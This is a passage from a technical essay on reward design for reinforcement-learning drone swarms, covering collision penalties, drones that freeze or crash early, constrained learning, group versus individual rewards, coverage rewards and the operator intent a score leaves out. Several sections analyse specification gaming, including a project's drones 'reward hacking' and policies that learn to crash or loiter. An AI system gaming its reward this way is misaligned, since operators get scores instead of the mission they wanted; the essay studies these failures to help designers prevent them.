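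Readers often can't work out how many metres of progress a collision is worth. *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts 10 for a collision and rewards progress towards the goal, but its published formula omits the weight of each term. The drone flew outdoors among trees, and in simulation it succeeded in about 80% of flights at 4 m/s through a field of large and small obstacles, where three established planners each succeeded in less than 40%. Near very large obstacles, however, it still tended to fly forward as fast as it could to collect the reward, and no single set of training parameters produced a policy that worked in every simulated scene. One plausible reason is that a weight that makes a drone careful enough in one scene makes it reckless in another.

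*Multi-UAV Formation Control with Static and Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a random search to find a reward function that balances directed flight, obstacle avoidance and keeping formation. Such a search can find weights that work well in simulation, but it does not establish whether an operator would accept the trade-off those weights imply. Establishing that requires asking the operator, for instance, what chance of a crash would make two flights equally acceptable.

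### Standing off and freezing

When the collision penalty is large, a drone can score well by keeping its distance. Under Batra and colleagues' coefficients, a drone hovering 1 m from its target gains at most 1 point, after discounting, by flying to it. If flying there has more than a 20% chance of causing an immediate collision, the drone scores better on average by staying where it is. With a collision penalty ten times as large, the threshold falls to 2%. The simulated robots at Delft that learned to stay still under a large collision penalty are an extreme case of this behaviour.

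Keeping away from other drones does more harm on a survey than in formation flying. A drone that stops 1 m short of its place in a formation is almost where it should be, but one that waits at the edge of the flooded zone because seven others are inside may photograph almost nothing.

Drones can stay too far from their targets because of how their network handles information about neighbours, even when the exchange rate between collisions and metres is reasonable. Batra and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the same reward. One averaged the information about all visible neighbours, while the other learned to give more weight to the neighbours that mattered most. In dense formations, the averaging network kept its drones further from their targets to avoid collisions. The other network did best on both distance and collisions. If drones keep their distance because their network handles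 this information poorly, changing the penalty only trades distance from the target against collisions.

In a crowded space, a drone can also freeze when it would do better to move. Suppose a drone is 1 m from its target and has to pass between two neighbours to get there. For half a second, its distance from each neighbour would be three-quarters of that at which the separation penalty begins. It would lose 2.5 points per second for each neighbour, or 2.5 points in all. At the target, it would gain 1 point per second compared with staying put, so it would recover the loss in 2.5 seconds. But discounting reduces the penalty for crossing only to about 2 points, while it limits the gain from being 1 m closer for ever to 1 point. The policy with the highest discounted return therefore leaves the drone where it is, even with ten seconds of flight remaining.

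Some systems freeze by design. Wu and colleagues pass each action through a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action with the nearest safe one. If the filter finds no safe action, the drone hovers. This is a reasonable emergency rule, but two drones that meet in a narrow gap could both hover there indefinitely. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) addresses conflicts of this kind and reports that three real drones passed through two shared waypoints and completed their task in 12.95 seconds.

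### Crashing early

A drone that loses points at every step can stop the losses by ending the flight. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning software, includes one that isolates this incentive. The software can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. If it loses 1 point at every step, the best policy is to end the episode at once.

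A drone can escape a distance penalty by crashing. Suppose the simulator deducts 1 point per second for each metre between a flood drone and the centre of the zone, and 5 points for a collision, which ends the flight. A perfect flight to the centre loses about 200,000 points, because the distance penalty accumulates all the way there. A drone that hits the ground after one second loses only about 2,000 points for distance and 5 for the crash.

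The designer could stop early crashing by raising the collision penalty to about 198,000 points, at which the perfect flight would score better. But the larger penalty would also encourage drones to stay away from the zone. A drone over the centre with 700 seconds left would score better by spending all that time 280 m away, which is 180 m outside the zone, than by accepting one collision.

Removing the incentive to crash is safer. The simulator can keep deducting points for a crashed drone's distance until minute 15, so that a drone that crashes at the launch point loses about 1.8 million points. A reward for progress that also penalises retreat works too, because a drone that stays still loses no points and so has no penalty to avoid by crashing.

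Xu and colleagues end an episode when the drone collides. They also reward progress and add a positive reward at every step that increases with the distance to the nearest obstacle, so a drone that crashes loses those future rewards. However, the drone keeps collecting the second reward for as long as it loiters in open space, and without the reward weights it is impossible to tell whether loitering could outscore reaching the goal.

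### Four drones and one target

*Off Policy or On Policy?*, a small 2026 course project by Shaffer and Carruth at Stanford University, shows several of these problems in one experiment. Shaffer and Carruth trained four simulated drones to fly to within 0.5 m of a target and stay there. The drones always started in the same square, 30 cm on a side, and the target was always offset from the square's centre by 1 m along each horizontal axis and 1 m upward. Each flight lasted 500 steps, or just under 17 seconds.

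At every step, the swarm gains 1 point for each drone within 0.5 m of the target and loses 1 point per metre for each drone outside. It also loses 1 point for each pair of drones less than 0.1 m apart, and gains up to 3 points for spreading out. The highest possible score is 7 points per step, or 3,500 per flight.

Shaffer and Carruth compared two learning algorithms, MAPPO and MASAC, and varied what each drone could observe about the others. MAPPO is a multi-agent form of Proximal Policy Optimization, which learns from recent flights. MASAC, a multi-agent form of soft actor-critic, also reuses older experience. The table gives averages across training runs, using each run's best evaluation.

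| Algorithm and observation | Reward | Collisions counted | Drones reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAC, own state only | 2,763 | 7.7 | 4 |
| MASAC, own state and nearest neighbour | 3,225 | 0 | 4 |
| MAPPO, own state and all neighbours | −778 | 0 | 0 |
| MAPPO with attention, own state and all neighbours | 744 | 0 | 2.6 |

The MASAC drones without neighbour data scored 2,763 despite their collisions. If the collision count, like the penalty, includes each colliding pair at every step, 7.7 collisions took about 8 points off the score. One drone inside the target area earns that much in 8 steps, about a quarter of a second. Shaffer and Carruth call this reward hacking, because the drones gained reward by staying near the target even though this led to more collisions.

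When the drones had data on their nearest neighbour, the score rose by 462 points and the collision count fell to zero. Avoiding the penalty can explain only about 8 of those points. The rest must have come from reaching the target sooner, staying there longer or spreading out better. The higher score accompanied safer flight here, but it did not measure safety.

The MAPPO drones that never reached the target had a perfect collision record. But the collision count includes only drones that come within 0.1 m of each other, so it leaves out crashes into the ground. In one of the three training runs of MAPPO with attention, the drones learned to crash immediately and spent most of the flight on the ground, yet the table shows no collisions.

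However, ground crashes probably do not explain the score of −778. The target was 1.5 m above the ground, so four drones lying on the ground would lose at least 6 points per step for distance and recover at most 3 for spreading out. Over 500 steps, that comes to −1,500 at best. In the evaluations that produced −778, the drones must have spent a good part of the flight in the air, short of the target.

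Shaffer and Carruth feared that drones would crash to escape further penalties, so they never ended a flight early. In one run the drones learned to crash anyway, even though lying on the ground scored badly. They suspect that crashes filled the recent experience from which the algorithm learns, leaving few examples of better behaviour, and that the shared policy spread crashing to all four drones. This was a failure to learn rather than a way of gaining reward, and a different penalty might not have prevented it.

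The results come from only a few training runs per setting, with one fixed target, so they are weak evidence about which algorithm is better. But the calculation of what a collision is worth in metres depends only on the reward function.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

The main reply to these problems is to stop treating a collision as something a drone can pay for. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer keeps a separate count of harm, called the cost, and sets a limit on it. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that respect the limit:

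$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le c_{\max}$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected cost and $c_{\max}$ is the limit.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, illustrates the difference between limiting a cost and penalising it with an exercise. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the limit is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy because its return is higher, but only the second is within the limit. A penalty of 3 points per unit of cost would also select the second, by 55 to 54. But if the first policy's return were 190, the penalty would have to exceed about 17. The limit of 8 selects the second policy in both cases, and the designer doesn't need to know the returns in advance to set it.

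A common way to enforce the limit is a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as a penalty per unit of cost that training adjusts:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - c_{\max})\right)$$

$\lambda$ rises when the average cost $\bar{C}$ of recent flights is above the limit and falls when it is below. A higher $\lambda$ means the next update punishes risky actions more heavily, and $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. There is still an exchange rate, but the designer chooses the limit and training adjusts the rate to meet it.

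Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, used this method to train a simulated drone to fly through a 40 m by 40 m field of cylinders. The cost at each step is 1 for a collision, plus a smaller amount if the drone comes within a set distance of an obstacle. They trained the same network with and without the constraint, and counted a flight as a success if the drone reached its goal without colliding. The constraint raised the success rate from 0.87 to 0.97 with 100 obstacles, from 0.70 to 0.91 with 200, and from 0.66 to 0.87 with 300.

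These large gains don't show that a limit is better than a well-chosen penalty. The unconstrained drone had no extra penalty in place of the limit, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger total penalty for flying near obstacles. The constrained drone's reward also still deducts 50 points for a collision but only 20 for leaving the permitted height range, so that part of the reward favours breaking the height limit over hitting an obstacle. In the flood mission, where the operator forbids low flight over people, that preference could be the opposite of what the operator wants.

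*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) provides the missing kind of comparison by testing a constrained method against penalty-based training and against versions of the same method with a fixed multiplier.

Zhang and colleagues limit the average cost per step but do not state the value they chose. A limit of 0.001 would allow an average of 0.9 collisions per 900-step flight, so nine flights without a collision and one with nine would satisfy it. The textbook distinguishes safety on average from safety in every state, and a ban on low flight over people clearly requires the second. Combining collisions and near misses in one cost also adds another exchange rate, because the designer has to decide how many near misses equal a collision.

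A limit of zero is a problem because the average cost can never fall below it, so the multiplier $\lambda$ rises after every collision and never falls. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit at zero and caps the multiplier. Once $\lambda$ reaches the cap, it works like a fixed penalty again, and varying the cap produces a range of compromises between covering the targets and avoiding collisions.

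The designer must also choose the multiplier's starting value and how fast it changes. For teams of three to eight drones carrying a shared load, *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a fixed penalty with several multiplier settings, some with $\eta$ set to $10^{-7}$. At that rate, a million updates with the limit exceeded by 1 each time would raise the multiplier by only 0.1, so the starting value matters almost as much as a hand-picked penalty would. After the comparison, the paper adopts a different algorithm for its system.

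A multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit, so even one that eventually settles at the right value allows violations along the way. Those collisions matter little in a simulator, but they would be a serious objection to training on real aircraft. The trials by Zhang and colleagues also involved a single drone among fixed obstacles. In a swarm, whether one drone keeps within its limit depends on the actions of its neighbours, whose policies also change during training.

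A constraint on collisions also doesn't change the rest of the reward. Eight drones parked at the launch point satisfy any collision limit, and only the reward makes them leave. If that reward is for closeness to the centre of the flood, the drones will hover there even under a perfectly enforced limit of zero collisions, as they would with the planner that uses safe regions.

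## Scoring the group rather than each drone

If eight drones hover close to their targets over the centre of the flood without colliding, each gets an excellent score, so the sum of their scores is high. But the operator wants a complete set of images, and eight pictures of the same rooftops are little more useful than one.

### Eight good scores and a poor survey

Suppose each drone now carries a wider camera that covers a circle of ground with a radius of 20 m. That is 1,257 square metres, or 4% of the flooded zone. If all eight drones hover within 5 m of the centre, their cameras cover only ground within 25 m of it, which is at most $(25/100)^2$, or about 6%, of the zone.

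If the drones instead space themselves evenly on a circle 60 m from the zone's centre, neighbours are 46 m apart. Each drone's view is 40 m wide, so the eight views don't overlap. They all lie inside the zone and together cover 32% of it.

The cluster scores better under the distance penalty. The eight drones' distances to the centre add up to at most 40 m in the cluster, compared with 480 m in the ring. At 1 point per metre per second, the ring loses at least 308,000 more points over the 700 seconds left after the outward flight. A collision penalty doesn't change the ranking, because neighbouring drones spaced evenly on a circle of 5 m radius are still 3.8 m apart. A reward for time inside the zone gives both arrangements the same score.

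Rewarding each drone for the area its own camera sees, instead of for closeness, also fails. Each drone sees 1,257 square metres whether or not the drones are clustered, so the eight scores add up to about 10,050 either way. When the drones are clustered, the total includes the same ground up to eight times, but the operator counts it only once.

Even the ring leaves two-thirds of the zone unseen, and no other arrangement of eight hovering drones covers more. The drones have to move to see the rest, and where each should go next depends on what the others have already photographed.

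Individual scores do add up to the group's result when the work divides into separate parts. *RaCIL* (Bansal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) gives each simulated drone its own target. A drone gains 10,000 points for reaching that target and loses 10,000 for reaching another drone's target or hitting another drone. A planner could similarly divide the flood into eight sectors and assign one to each drone. This works well while all eight keep flying, but if one drops out, the others earn no points for photographing its sector, even though they have plenty of time.

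### Selfish drones in a crowd

Ourari, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated drones with separate targets in shared airspace, using a reward they call selfish. Each drone gains points for flying towards its own goal and loses 1 point per step for every other drone within 7 m.

In one test, drones collected packages around a circle of fixed size for 100 seconds. Each drone collected 15.25 packages on average in a group of four, 7.62 in a group of eight and 4.14 in a group of fourteen. The group totals were therefore about 61, 61 and 58 packages, so adding ten drones to the first four did not increase the total. Each added drone still earned points for its own packages and lost none for the packages it stopped others from collecting by getting in their way.

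The circle may have been too small for more traffic, and Ourari and colleagues did not train a swarm on a shared reward for comparison. Their drones did far better than two established hand-written methods, one of which collected nothing with ten or more drones.

Batra and colleagues also reward each drone for its own distance and collisions. In 2021 they took policies trained with eight drones and tested them in larger swarms, first unchanged and then after further training at the new size. This training took about four hours, a fifth of the original time. Each drone observed only six neighbours throughout.

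| Drones | Collisions per drone per minute | Mean distance to target | Collisions after further training | Distance after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.42 m | 0.00 | 0.41 m |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.86 m | 0.16 | 0.81 m |
| 64 | 5.36 | 1.70 m | 0.29 | 1.12 m |
| 128 | 8.63 | 4.32 m | 1.37 | 3.05 m |

Per-drone averages make the largest swarm look safer than it is for people underneath. At 128 drones, 8.63 collisions per drone per minute comes to about 1,100 a minute across the swarm, counting each collision once for each drone involved. After further training, the total is still about 175 a minute.

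Most of the extra collisions at that size came from cascades, in which one collision affects several drones. An individual reward assigns blame for a cascade badly. The drone that causes the first collision loses 5 points, and so does every drone that is later knocked into a neighbour through no fault of its own. The first drone loses nothing more unless it is hit again.

Lack of space near the targets explains only part of the growth in distance. Even if all 128 drones had the same target and kept 20 cm apart, they would fit in a sphere a little over a metre across.

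Batra and colleagues included a scenario in which all the drones share one target, which at most one can occupy. There, as in other dense formations, drones using the averaging network stayed back to avoid collisions, which counts as worse performance under the distance term. On a survey, spreading out would be an improvement, but the gaps would have to be tens of metres.

In *LEARN*, a later paper from the same laboratory, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved the drones into cluttered spaces and put all the sensing and computing on board. They flew six real drones and simulated up to 24. In simulation, their success rate was 10% higher than that of two leading methods, with much less computing and sensing. The reward covers following a planned path, avoiding obstacles and other drones, and flying smoothly, but has no term for what the swarm achieves together.

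A per-drone success rate can hide how often the whole team succeeds. If each of 24 drones independently had a 95% chance of reaching its target, all 24 would do so in only 29% of flights. A task that needs all 24 would therefore fail on most flights, though a survey could usually still be completed after losing one or two drones.

A swarm can also keep its drones safely separated while performing its mission badly. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a communications swarm trained with five drones and tested with six to ten. The policy never broke the minimum separation with up to nine drones, and a safety filter caught the few violations with ten. Over the same tests, data throughput fell 91%, from 39.78 to 3.49 megabits per second. The paper attributes this to the physical limits of radio rather than to the learning. If that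 is right, the group would have done better with fewer drones, but a separation score would not show this.

### Paying every drone the same

A shared reward gives every drone the group's score, so no drone gains by getting in another's way. For the flood, the score could be the area of new ground the swarm sees each second. But the learning algorithm must then work out which drones' actions raised or lowered the score. This credit-assignment problem gets harder as the swarm grows.

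A flood drone that flies over new ground at 5 m/s adds 200 square metres per second to the score, and an idle one adds nothing. If each of the other seven drones is over new ground half the time, at random, together they add an average of 700 square metres per second, with a standard deviation of about 265. This variation is larger than the difference of 200 between working and idling. With 127 other drones, the standard deviation is about 1,130, and the algorithm needs about 18 times as many samples to detect the same difference as it does with seven.

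Shared rewards can also produce idle drones. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem. As *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's experiments can disrupt the first agent's behavior and lower their shared score, which discourages the second agent from exploring. In the flood, a drone waiting at the edge of the zone would receive the full reward for the ground its teammates photographed.

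Sunehag and colleagues trained a network to split the team's expected return into a part for each agent, which improved results across their tests. But a split can go wrong when two agents do the same job. In an example from *Locality Matters* (2021), a learned split wrongly assigns a reward of 2 when two agents share one landmark. Suppose the landmark is worth 1 if anyone covers it. A formula that adds a separate term for each agent must give either agent 1 for covering it alone, so it gives 2 when both are there. Correcting this requires another term that depends on both agents.

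*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) compared shared and individual rewards. Its simulated drones divide up jobs, such as inspecting wind turbines, that appear at random points on a grid. A mission succeeds if the drones finish every job and all have enough battery to get home. With 10 drones on a 5 by 5 grid, the two rewards gave similar success rates. With 26 drones on an 8 by 8 grid, the success rate dropped drastically under the shared reward but stayed close to 100% under the individual reward.

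This is good evidence that credit assignment matters, but it doesn't show that selfish rewards work in general. The simulation assumes that drones avoid collisions automatically, so they cannot obstruct each other. The individual reward is also less selfish than its name suggests. It is based on how much a drone's own action reduces the team's remaining work, so a drone gets no reward for visiting a finished turbine. All the drones also receive a bonus for remaining battery once the mission is complete.

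### Mixing the two

A designer can add a fraction of the group's score to each drone's own. In *Shared Backbone PPO for Multi-UAV Communication Coverage with Connection Preservation* (2026), drones provide radio coverage to users on the ground. Each drone earns 1 point for every user it covers and 0.1 for every user the others cover.

With a weight of 0.1, a user covered by a teammate adds a tenth as much to a drone's score as a user it covers itself. A drone that takes over a user from a neighbour therefore gains 0.9 points, although the group covers nobody new. Giving up one of its own users raises its score only if its teammates gain more than ten.

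The formula then divides the result by the drone's power consumption, to discourage waste. But a drone that covers nobody starts from −1, so its total is negative if the others cover fewer than ten users. Dividing a negative total by a higher power consumption brings it closer to zero, so the drone would score better by wasting power.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks*, separate the team's reward from each drone's own. In their simulation, five drones relay messages between ground vehicles. A shared reward, which includes total throughput, trains a central value function. Each drone's policy learns from that drone's throughput, plus a weighted signal of how much better the team did than the value function predicted.

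The swarm trained on a mixture of the two rewards carried more data than one following hand-written rules. However, this result comes from a single training run, and no swarm was trained on either reward alone, so it is unclear how much the mixture contributed.

### Paying for the difference a drone makes

A difference reward measures what a drone adds to the group. It is the group's score minus the score the group would have had without that drone:

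$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

Let $G$ be the area of ground that two flood drones see together. Each camera alone sees 1,257 square metres. The table gives each drone's reward under the three schemes.

| Distance between the drones | Individual reward | Shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1,257 | 1,257 | 0 |
| 20 m | 1,257 | 2,022 | 765 |
| 40 m | 1,257 | 2,513 | 1,257 |

At 20 m apart, the two views overlap by 491 square metres and together cover 2,022. The first drone would see 1,257 on its own, so the second adds $2{,}022 - 1{,}257 = 765$. If the second drone moves another 20 m away, its difference reward and the group's score both rise by 491, but its individual reward doesn't change.

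Because $G_{-i}$ does not depend on what drone $i$ does, any action that raises the drone's difference reward raises the group's score by the same amount. The subtraction also removes most of the noise that makes shared rewards hard to learn from. If seven other drones are photographing ground elsewhere, their contribution appears in both $G$ and $G_{-i}$ and cancels.

In the package test, the six drones added to a group of eight collected about four packages each, but the group's total fell by three. By this calculation, their joint contribution was slightly negative, although a difference that small in an average of four runs could be due to chance.

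A difference reward gives a backup drone no credit, because the group's score is the same without that drone. If the operator wants two drones over a critical spot, the training simulation has to include failures. Suppose each drone has a 10% chance of failing. One drone over the spot then covers 1,131 square metres on average and two cover 1,244, so the second drone's reward is about 113.

*Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) uses a leave-one-out calculation, which gives a scout no credit if the team's coverage would be the same without it. The method also gives every scout a small, equal share of credit so that such a scout keeps learning.

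Computing $G_{-i}$ is easy for a camera survey, since the simulator only has to leave out one drone's circle. It is harder for a relay network, where the other drones might have flown differently without drone $i$. COMA, an established method built on the same idea, trains a central network to estimate each agent's contribution. Huang, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms*, object that this network's input grows too quickly with the size of the swarm. They also note that such methods usually work better with a short list of possible actions than with continuous flight controls. They instead hand-design an individual reward that leads drones around obstacles along separate paths, which works for avoiding collisions but does not divide up a survey.

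### Paying for new ground

A coverage reward counts each patch of ground only the first time any drone sees it. Without discounting, the total reward for a flight equals the total area seen, so the swarm gains nothing by hovering, flying back and forth, or photographing the same roof repeatedly.

Rewarding the total area photographed at every step would be a mistake, because flood drones that had photographed half the zone would earn 15,700 points per second whether or not they moved. *IMAGINE* (2026), which presents a simulator for indoor exploration, reports that rewarding only newly discovered area effectively countered passive behaviour.

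Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, trained three simulated drones to map a grid of 2,500 cells while their radio links kept failing. All three receive the same reward at each step:

$$r_t = 0.4\,(n_t - c) - 0.02\,o_t - 0.8\,k_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of cells that any drone sees for the first time, and $c$ is a constant penalty that discourages stalling. The overlap count $o_t$ is meant to discourage duplicated work, and $k_t$ is the number of pairs of drones closer than a safe distance.

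When each link failed 30% of the time, the drones covered 91% of the grid, compared with 92.4% when every link worked. They also averaged 8.7 collisions per flight. The penalty for one step of unsafe closeness equals the reward for covering two new cells, which are less than a thousandth of the map, so the drones have little incentive to keep apart if that slows the survey.

Karakasis and Saad say the overlap penalty discourages drones from revisiting ground their teammates have covered, but as written it counts only cells that two drones discover in the same step. A drone that flies over ground a teammate mapped a minute earlier incurs no overlap penalty. It also earns nothing there, so the reward discourages the detour only through lost time.

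*Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026) uses a repulsion term with a 300 m radius to discourage drones from choosing the same targets. The term also penalises two drones that are close together but searching different ground, and in the flood it would apply to every pair inside the 200 m zone. *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026) measures duplication more directly, as the share of covered ground points within range of more than one drone. By that measure, the flood ring has no duplication, while most of the cluster's coverage is duplicated.

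Even a well-written coverage reward can fail to measure what the mission needs. The simulator that Karakasis and Saad use credits a cell as soon as any drone sees it, whether or not the drone reports it. In a test with all links between the drones cut for the whole flight, the swarm still covered 83% of the grid, although no drone could share what it had seen. If a drone photographed its share of a flooded area and crashed before sending the pictures, the flood coordinator would get nothing from it, but the reward would still count all the ground it had photographed. Crediting ground only when a usable picture arrives would fix this, but the simulator would have to model the radio link.

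A coverage reward also gives drones as much credit for covering an empty field as for covering a street of flooded houses. Chandra and Ng (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response*, trained simulated drones to monitor fires and removed the parts of the reward one at a time. In a scenario with a single fire, drones trained without the bonus for discovering fires visited the most squares, about 200 compared with 180 for most other versions. But they saw an average of 0.6 fires per flight, while drones trained on the other versions nearly always saw the fire. The evidence is weak because each version had only one training run, and because removing the bonus slightly increased the number of fires seen in a scenario with a line of eight.

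*PA-SaR* (2026), a system for search and rescue with several robots, rewards each newly detected victim separately. It uses coverage partly as a shaping potential, which guides the robots while finds are still rare. It also rewards the coverage achieved by the end of the episode, so the designer still has to decide how much covering empty ground should count relative to finding a person.

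## What the mission requires that the score leaves out

Rewards for covering new ground and finding targets bring the score closer to what the operator wants, but many drones train without them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue system in which the network that steers the drone earns most of its reward for copying a hand-written rule. The rule pulls the drone towards its target and pushes it away from any obstacle within 1 m. The network also gains points for reaching the goal and loses them for collisions. None of these terms depends on whether there is anyone at the target to rescue.

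### Two flights with the same score

Suppose the eight flood drones reach the zone and fly in circles around its centre, one at a radius of 10 m, one at 30 m, and two each at 50, 70 and 90 m. They fly at 5 m/s, and each photographs a strip 20 m wide, so together the strips cover the whole zone. Drones that share a circle start on opposite sides. Photographing the whole zone takes 57 seconds, the time a drone needs to fly half of the outermost circle. The drones stay well above the rooftops, send their pictures as they go and keep circling until minute 15.

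Suppose the drones fly to the same circles but stop there and hover. Each sees a patch about 20 m across, so together they see 8% of the zone. They hover at rooftop height over stranded people, and a radio fault prevents any picture from reaching the coordinator.

The surveying swarm and the hovering swarm get the same score. A drone on a circle is always the same distance from the centre, whether it moves along it or hovers. The eight drones' distances add up to 460 m in both cases, so at 1 point per metre per second each swarm loses 322,000 points over the last 700 seconds. If the reward uses horizontal distance, height makes no difference. Neither swarm has a collision, and they also tie on progress, time inside the zone and arrival bonuses.

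The surveying swarm gives the coordinator a complete set of pictures within four and a half minutes of launch, while the hovering swarm delivers nothing and breaks the operator's rule about people.

### What else the operator asked for

The tie is possible because the score depends only on where the drones are relative to the centre and to each other. The table lists each part of the operator's intent for the flood and how it affects a score for distance and collisions.

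| Part of the intent | In the flood mission | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Boat crews learn where people are stranded | None; a drone with a broken camera can score as well as a working one |
| End state | The coordinator has all the pictures at minute 15 | None |
| Order of priorities | People's safety, then the pictures, then the aircraft | The weights set an order, which may be a different one |
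| People and property below | No low flight over people | None before a crash, and a crash onto a person loses no more than one into a tree |
| Energy for the return | Enough charge to fly 2 km home | Leaving in time loses points |
| Delivery of information | The pictures reach the coordinator | None, or a loss if a drone must leave the zone to send them |
| A target that has moved or no longer matters | The water spreads, or a helicopter crew has already searched the zone | Drones still score best at the old centre |
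| When to stop | Fly home once the last picture has arrived | Leaving early loses points |

Some of these omissions make the score reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose each battery lasts 1,000 seconds, so a drone over the centre has to leave by second 800 to get home. When scoring stops at minute 15, that drone is 1 km away and has lost about 50,000 more points than a drone that stayed. The drone that stayed has only enough charge for half the journey home, so it comes down in open country or in the water, but it loses no points for that because scoring has ended.

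Delivering live pictures can require a drone to stay outside the zone. If the radios reach 1.2 km and the coordinator is at the launch point, the pictures can only arrive through a drone hovering roughly halfway. The other seven drones depend on this one, but it loses 1,000 points per second under a distance penalty and earns nothing under a reward for time in the zone. If all eight run copies of a policy trained on such a reward, nothing in their training encourages any of them to stop halfway.

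An order of priorities is also hard to express as a sum of weighted terms. Suppose the designer puts people first by deducting 1,000 points for each low pass over them. A drone can recover those points by staying 10 m closer to the centre for 100 seconds. For that priority to hold on every possible flight, the deduction would have to exceed the most a drone could gain by breaking the rule, which could be as much as 1.8 million points for a drone launched 2 km away.

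If the flood spreads and the streets that matter are now 300 m downstream, a drone that follows the water scores 300 points per second less than one at the old centre. Some systems avoid this by changing the objective in flight. In *UAVGENT* (2026), an officer describes a search in a forest, and a language model assigns each drone locations to inspect. When a drone finds the missing person, the model switches the mission from searching to assisting and sends the whole swarm to surround that person. This suits a search for one person, but in the flood it would leave most of the zone unsearched once a drone found the first survivor.

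### Wrong reward, faulty sensing or wrong training conditions

A failed mission does not prove the reward was wrong. Drones that hover in the wrong place may have a good reward and a bad position estimate, or they may have learned in a simulator with no wind.

Babarytskyi (2026), in *Feasibility Ceilings Before Learning*, describes a reward error that he first mistook for a failure to learn. He trained one policy to spread 25 simulated drones around the point where an approaching object was predicted to cross a plane. The reward averaged coverage over the drones, so the coverage term did not grow with their number, but it added a separation penalty for every pair that was too close. Twenty-five drones form 300 pairs, compared with 28 for eight drones. The penalty came to more than ten times the maximum coverage reward, so the drones scored best by scattering.

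With the faulty reward, the value function explained almost none of the variation in returns. It still explained none after Babarytskyi corrected the reward and the test geometry, so this symptom alone could not identify a faulty reward. After the corrections, the trained drones covered the crossing point in 15% of trials on average, compared with 14% for drones that never moved and 84% for a hand-written arrangement. By then the policy really had failed to learn. The fault in the original reward shows up when the scores are calculated, because scattered drones score higher than drones covering the point.

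The same paper calculates the effect of faulty sensing. If the estimate of the crossing point is off by one standard deviation in a constant direction, coverage falls by 14 percentage points, even if the drones are perfectly arranged around the estimated point. This calculation involves no learned policy, so the reward cannot be the cause. Faulty sensing may also explain why the Swarm Forge drones proposed civilian pickup trucks as targets.

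*From Ideal Motion to Flight-Executable Communications* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of training in the wrong conditions. The researchers trained four simulated drones to provide a radio service to ten users on the ground. In the simpler of their two simulators, each drone arrives exactly where its policy sends it. The best policy trained there averaged 6.79 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth. In the other simulator, a flight controller has six seconds to bring each drone to its position, and the drones often miss. The same policy achieved only 4.10 there.

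A policy trained with the flight controller reached 6.58, but its reward also included a penalty for missing the commanded position. The fall from 6.79 to 4.10 is better evidence because only the simulated flight changed.

Engineers can often separate these causes if they record both the drones' own estimates and their true positions:

- If the reward is wrong, the flight scores well even when they recalculate the score from the true positions, but the mission measure is poor.
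- If the sensing is faulty, the flight scores well on the drones' estimates and badly on the true positions. Feeding the true positions to the policy in a simulator restores its performance.
- If the training conditions were wrong, true positions do not help. The policy does well in its original simulator and badly in a realistic one, and retraining it there with the same reward should close much of the gap.

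These faults may occur together, and sometimes the task itself is impossible. Babarytskyi spent five rounds adjusting the reward for an earlier version with nine drones. He later worked out that even perfect placement would have covered the crossing point in only about 10% of trials.

### Goals given in words

If the reward omits the operator's intent, one remedy is to let the operator state it. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) represents commander's intent as goals and constraints, and trains software to infer both from a written description. An optimiser can then pursue the goals within the constraints.

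*Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) describes software trained to command up to ten military companies in a simulated ground battle. The team, from Airbus and the German armed forces, included the operator's current priority in the training as text, which the software receives along with the map and the state of the forces. The operator can change the priority during a run.

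The team wrote a separate reward for each priority. Training started with a fixed objective and extra rewards to guide learning, and later used randomly chosen objectives so that the policy learned which words went with which reward. A full training run took a billion simulation steps and about seven days. After training, the same policy moved its units differently when told to attack quickly than when told to keep its own losses low. A policy trained on three priorities learned more slowly at first than one trained on a single priority, but later overtook it.

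These results are weak evidence that the software follows the stated priority. Möbius and colleagues illustrate the change in behaviour with example runs, and their training curve shows how often the software won, not how often it followed that priority. They plan to extend the method to drones.

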